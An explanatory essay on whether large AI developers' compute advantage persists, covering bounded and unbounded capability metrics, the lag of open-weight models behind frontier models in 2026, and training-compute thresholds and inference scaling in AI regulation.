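The paper assumes that $1,000 buys 10^20 FLOP, so both developers start 0.85 above the floor of 1.7. The meek developer's distance from the floor then shrinks by 19 per cent a year and the leader's by 34 per cent.

| Year | Leader's budget | Meek developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
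|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps multiplying. Nobody can get below the floor, so the leader's advantage cannot exceed the meek developer's own distance from it, which halves about every 3.3 years. The last row is unrealistic because the leader would be spending roughly the world's yearly output on one training run. A real leader would have to slow its spending growth long before then, which would close the gap sooner.

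The result depends heavily on shared progress. If better methods helped only the leader and chips stopped getting cheaper, the meek developer would stay where it started and the gap would widen towards 0.85. Algorithms that help more at large scale would have a milder effect. If efficiency at small scale doubled only every 13 months, the rate implied by Forethought's figures for fixed compute, while the leader's progress stayed the same, the gap after ten years would be 0.17 instead of 0.09, and it would still close eventually, but much later.

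Gundlach and colleagues also borrow the ideal judge from Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach, using it to tell which of two models predicts text better, with a 5 per cent risk of error. In their example, the judge needs about 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty, which is still only a long paragraph. They accept that a tiny gap in loss may matter greatly in contests where each side looks for situations the other hasn't learned to handle. They are unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning, because the argument assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text.

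The case for convergence is stronger for people who want to run a good model rather than train one, which is most people. Gundlach and colleagues use a cautious estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability falls ninefold a year. A user on a fixed budget can then run a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. Under compute-optimal training, compute rises with the square of model size, so a ninefold increase in size corresponds to an 81-fold increase in training compute. The user can soon run the best model, but only if someone else has trained it and made it available.

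Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. The evidence of a narrowing gap is weaker for training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between cheap models and the best ones on a benchmark had narrowed sharply, but it seemed to be constant or growing when they used parameter count as a rough substitute for training compute.

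### Bounded and unbounded measures

A follow-up from the same MIT group shows that the answer depends on how one measures ability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write P(C) for the score of a model trained with effective compute C, and assume that the score changes smoothly and never falls as compute rises. One developer's compute grows by a factor of a each year and the other's by a larger factor, b. They call a metric meek if, whatever the growth rates and the starting compute C₀,

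P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

and mighty if a gap remains.

They prove that every metric with an upper limit is meek. A benchmark score can't exceed 100 per cent, so both developers' scores rise towards the same maximum and the gap disappears. For metrics with no upper limit, they prove that (leaving aside some that grow erratically) a metric is meek only if

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

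For the gap to close, the score must grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is itself extremely slow. Raising compute from 10^20 to 10^30 FLOP increases log log C by only about 11 per cent. If the score is exactly proportional to log log C, the gap stays constant, and if it grows faster, the gap can widen forever.

A capability index might rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. In the $1,000 example, the leader's advantage on that index would then grow by about 5.5 points a year indefinitely, while its advantage in loss shrinks towards zero.

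The same ability can look small on one measure and large on another. Suppose again that a single error ruins a task with many steps. If the chance of an error at each step is ε, the longest task a model completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps.

| Model | Chance of error per step | Success on a 100-step task | Longest task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model, early | 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
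| Smaller model, early | 2% | 13% | 34 steps |
| Leading model, later | 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 steps |
| Smaller model, later | 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps |

The gap in success rate on the 100-step task falls from 24 percentage points to 9, while the gap in task length grows from 35 steps to more than 6,000. Someone who needs only 100-step tasks will eventually have little reason to pay for the leading model, but a 5,000-step project will still require it.

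Fogelson and colleagues make a similar comparison using METR's time horizons, in a stylised projection that they say is not a forecast. Two developers start at GPT-4's level, and one then improves at about 55 per cent of the other's pace. On their assumptions, the gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls below 3 points by 2033. By then the leader's 50 per cent time horizon would be about 14,000 hours and the other developer's about 67 hours.

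A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a stronger engine. A stronger engine still matters in a match against other engines. In a winner-takes-all contest, such as a contract that goes to the best model, even a tiny advantage could win the whole prize.

Continued scaling therefore favours the largest developers in work where handling longer tasks or leading rivals keeps adding value, and much less in work where some fixed level of performance is good enough. But the theorems describe only the long run. Even on a "meek" metric, where the gap eventually shrinks, it usually grows first, and a regulator or investor may care most about the years when it is growing.

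### The gap to open-weight models in late 2026

The best available evidence on how far other developers trail the leaders comes from open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days by finding, for each open-weight model, the first date on which a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines several tests. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier.

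The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day each day until another strong open-weight model appears, so a single measurement can be misleading. Measured at release, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026. These figures do not show the lag shrinking steadily.

Other researchers find longer lags. Epoch AI compared scores on its capability index from January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, so developers can't see the questions. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of two leading open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026.

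| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Capability index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Capability index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
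| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The four-month figure favours open-weight models, because Epoch AI counts a model as having caught up when the difference is within statistical error. If the model must score strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in that period was 8 points. The best scores have risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so the gap also suggests a lag of nearly seven months. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public tests, which would explain why the models do worse on private ones.

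AISI's results fit the distinction between short and long tasks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about four months behind on narrow hacking tasks but nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from few tests. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

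None of this evidence tests the example of the $1,000 developer, because Amazon and Moonshot don't have fixed budgets. Followers can also learn from the methods the leaders publish and the answers their models give. With the growth rates in that example, the $1,000 developer takes 1.9 years to reach the loss that the leader reaches in one, and 9.7 years to reach what the leader reaches in five, so its lag in time keeps growing even while the gap in loss shrinks. The real lag has stayed within several months since 2023, so the makers of open-weight models must have improved almost as fast as the leaders.

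Epoch AI's figures show that a large lead in training compute can bring only a short lead in ability, though the compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

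Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 less than seven months later with roughly an eighty-sixth of the compute. Grok 4 was probably an inefficient model, but Kimi K2.5 also came within 2 points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of its estimated compute. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* discusses how Z.ai's small open-weight model could match leading public American ones, and its simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its work.

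The largest developers have nevertheless kept their lead. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Interconnects says open-weight models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. When progress speeds up, the same lag in time means a larger gap in ability. A four-month lag equals about 2 index points at 6 points a year, the typical rate for non-reasoning models, but nearly 5 points at the recent rate.

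Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic's November model, for example, scored well above Fable 5.2, so the lag behind the best existing model was longer than Raschka's 93 days.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Governments have used the link between compute and ability to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and a 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set one of 10^26. Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before a run begins.

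A compute threshold works only if ability and compute stay closely linked. GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, although Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude even some of Anthropic's 2026 frontier models. A regulator could lower the threshold as methods improve, but would then have to supervise many more developers.

Some dangers depend on what a model can do, even if other models can do it better. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Fogelson and colleagues give other examples, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, where most of the harm becomes possible once a model reaches a fixed level of ability. If methods and chips keep improving,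 small developers' models will eventually reach that level too.

Limits on compute can then delay the spread of such abilities but can't prevent it indefinitely. Fogelson and colleagues draw the same conclusion about export controls on chips, except where a country benefits from an ability that has no upper limit. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which trusted organisations can study powerful models before everyone has them, and AISI sees the delay as a chance to strengthen defences. The length of the delay depends on rules for open-weight releases as well as on compute. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risk applied to certain closed models and apparently not to open ones.

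### When the extra compute goes into answering

Training thresholds also ignore the compute that a model uses after training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled near GPT-4's scale, and considered what would happen if developers put most of their additional compute into inference. He suggested this rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

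A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall below both thresholds. If a user gave it 10,000 times the usual inference compute, then by the rule it would perform like a model trained with 2.8 orders of magnitude more compute, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The rule has limits, because many ways of using more inference compute eventually stop helping. But Ord noted that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much inference compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Including inference in the threshold would be awkward, because regulators would have to consider how each customer used a model as well as how the developer trained it. Ord suggested a lower training threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, though he thought this would make the rules more complex.

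Heavy use of inference would also change who could run the strongest systems. After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run very many copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much compute to reach the same ability, the developer can run only a hundredth as many. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them before they spread.

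If inference made up a larger share of a model's cost, downloading or stealing its weights would be worth less, because whoever had them would still need to pay to run the model. Rich users could buy better answers than poor users could. The effect on competition among developers is less clear. Ord thought there might be more room for smaller companies, since more of the cost would come with each customer instead of before the first sale. But a small company would still need a lot of hardware to serve a strong model to many people.

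So far, running costs haven't made open-weight models unattractive. In AISI's tests, a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Pretraining has improved quickly again in 2026, so Ord's assumption of a long stall hasn't held, but his objection to thresholds doesn't depend on that assumption.

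### When the extra compute goes into training

Ord reaches different conclusions if developers use inference to build better models. They could have a model reason at length to produce high-quality text, then train the next model on it. That would ease the data shortage and let pretraining keep growing, which would keep the advantage with developers who can afford large training runs.

A more powerful version repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, worked like this:

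1. A network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win.
2. A search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced better moves than the network alone.
3. DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of that search.
4. The improved network guided the next round of search.

After 40 days and 4.9 million games, the network played at about the level of a human professional without search, and far better than any person with it. Ord thinks a similar process might work for language models, but says it could stop helping early or work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

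If developers could train a model to match the results of long reasoning without much inference, they would pay for the reasoning once, during training. The largest developers could afford more rounds of this training, so their compute lead would matter more than it does when each user pays for inference. The weights would also be more valuable, because anyone who obtained them could run a strong model cheaply.

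Training thresholds would be harder to evade, since this compute is used to build the model. But Ord points out that the EU's threshold requires oversight only when a developer deploys the model, so a company could improve its systems through many rounds without outsiders knowing. He therefore recommends requiring developers to disclose what their best current models can do and any immediate plans for more capable ones.
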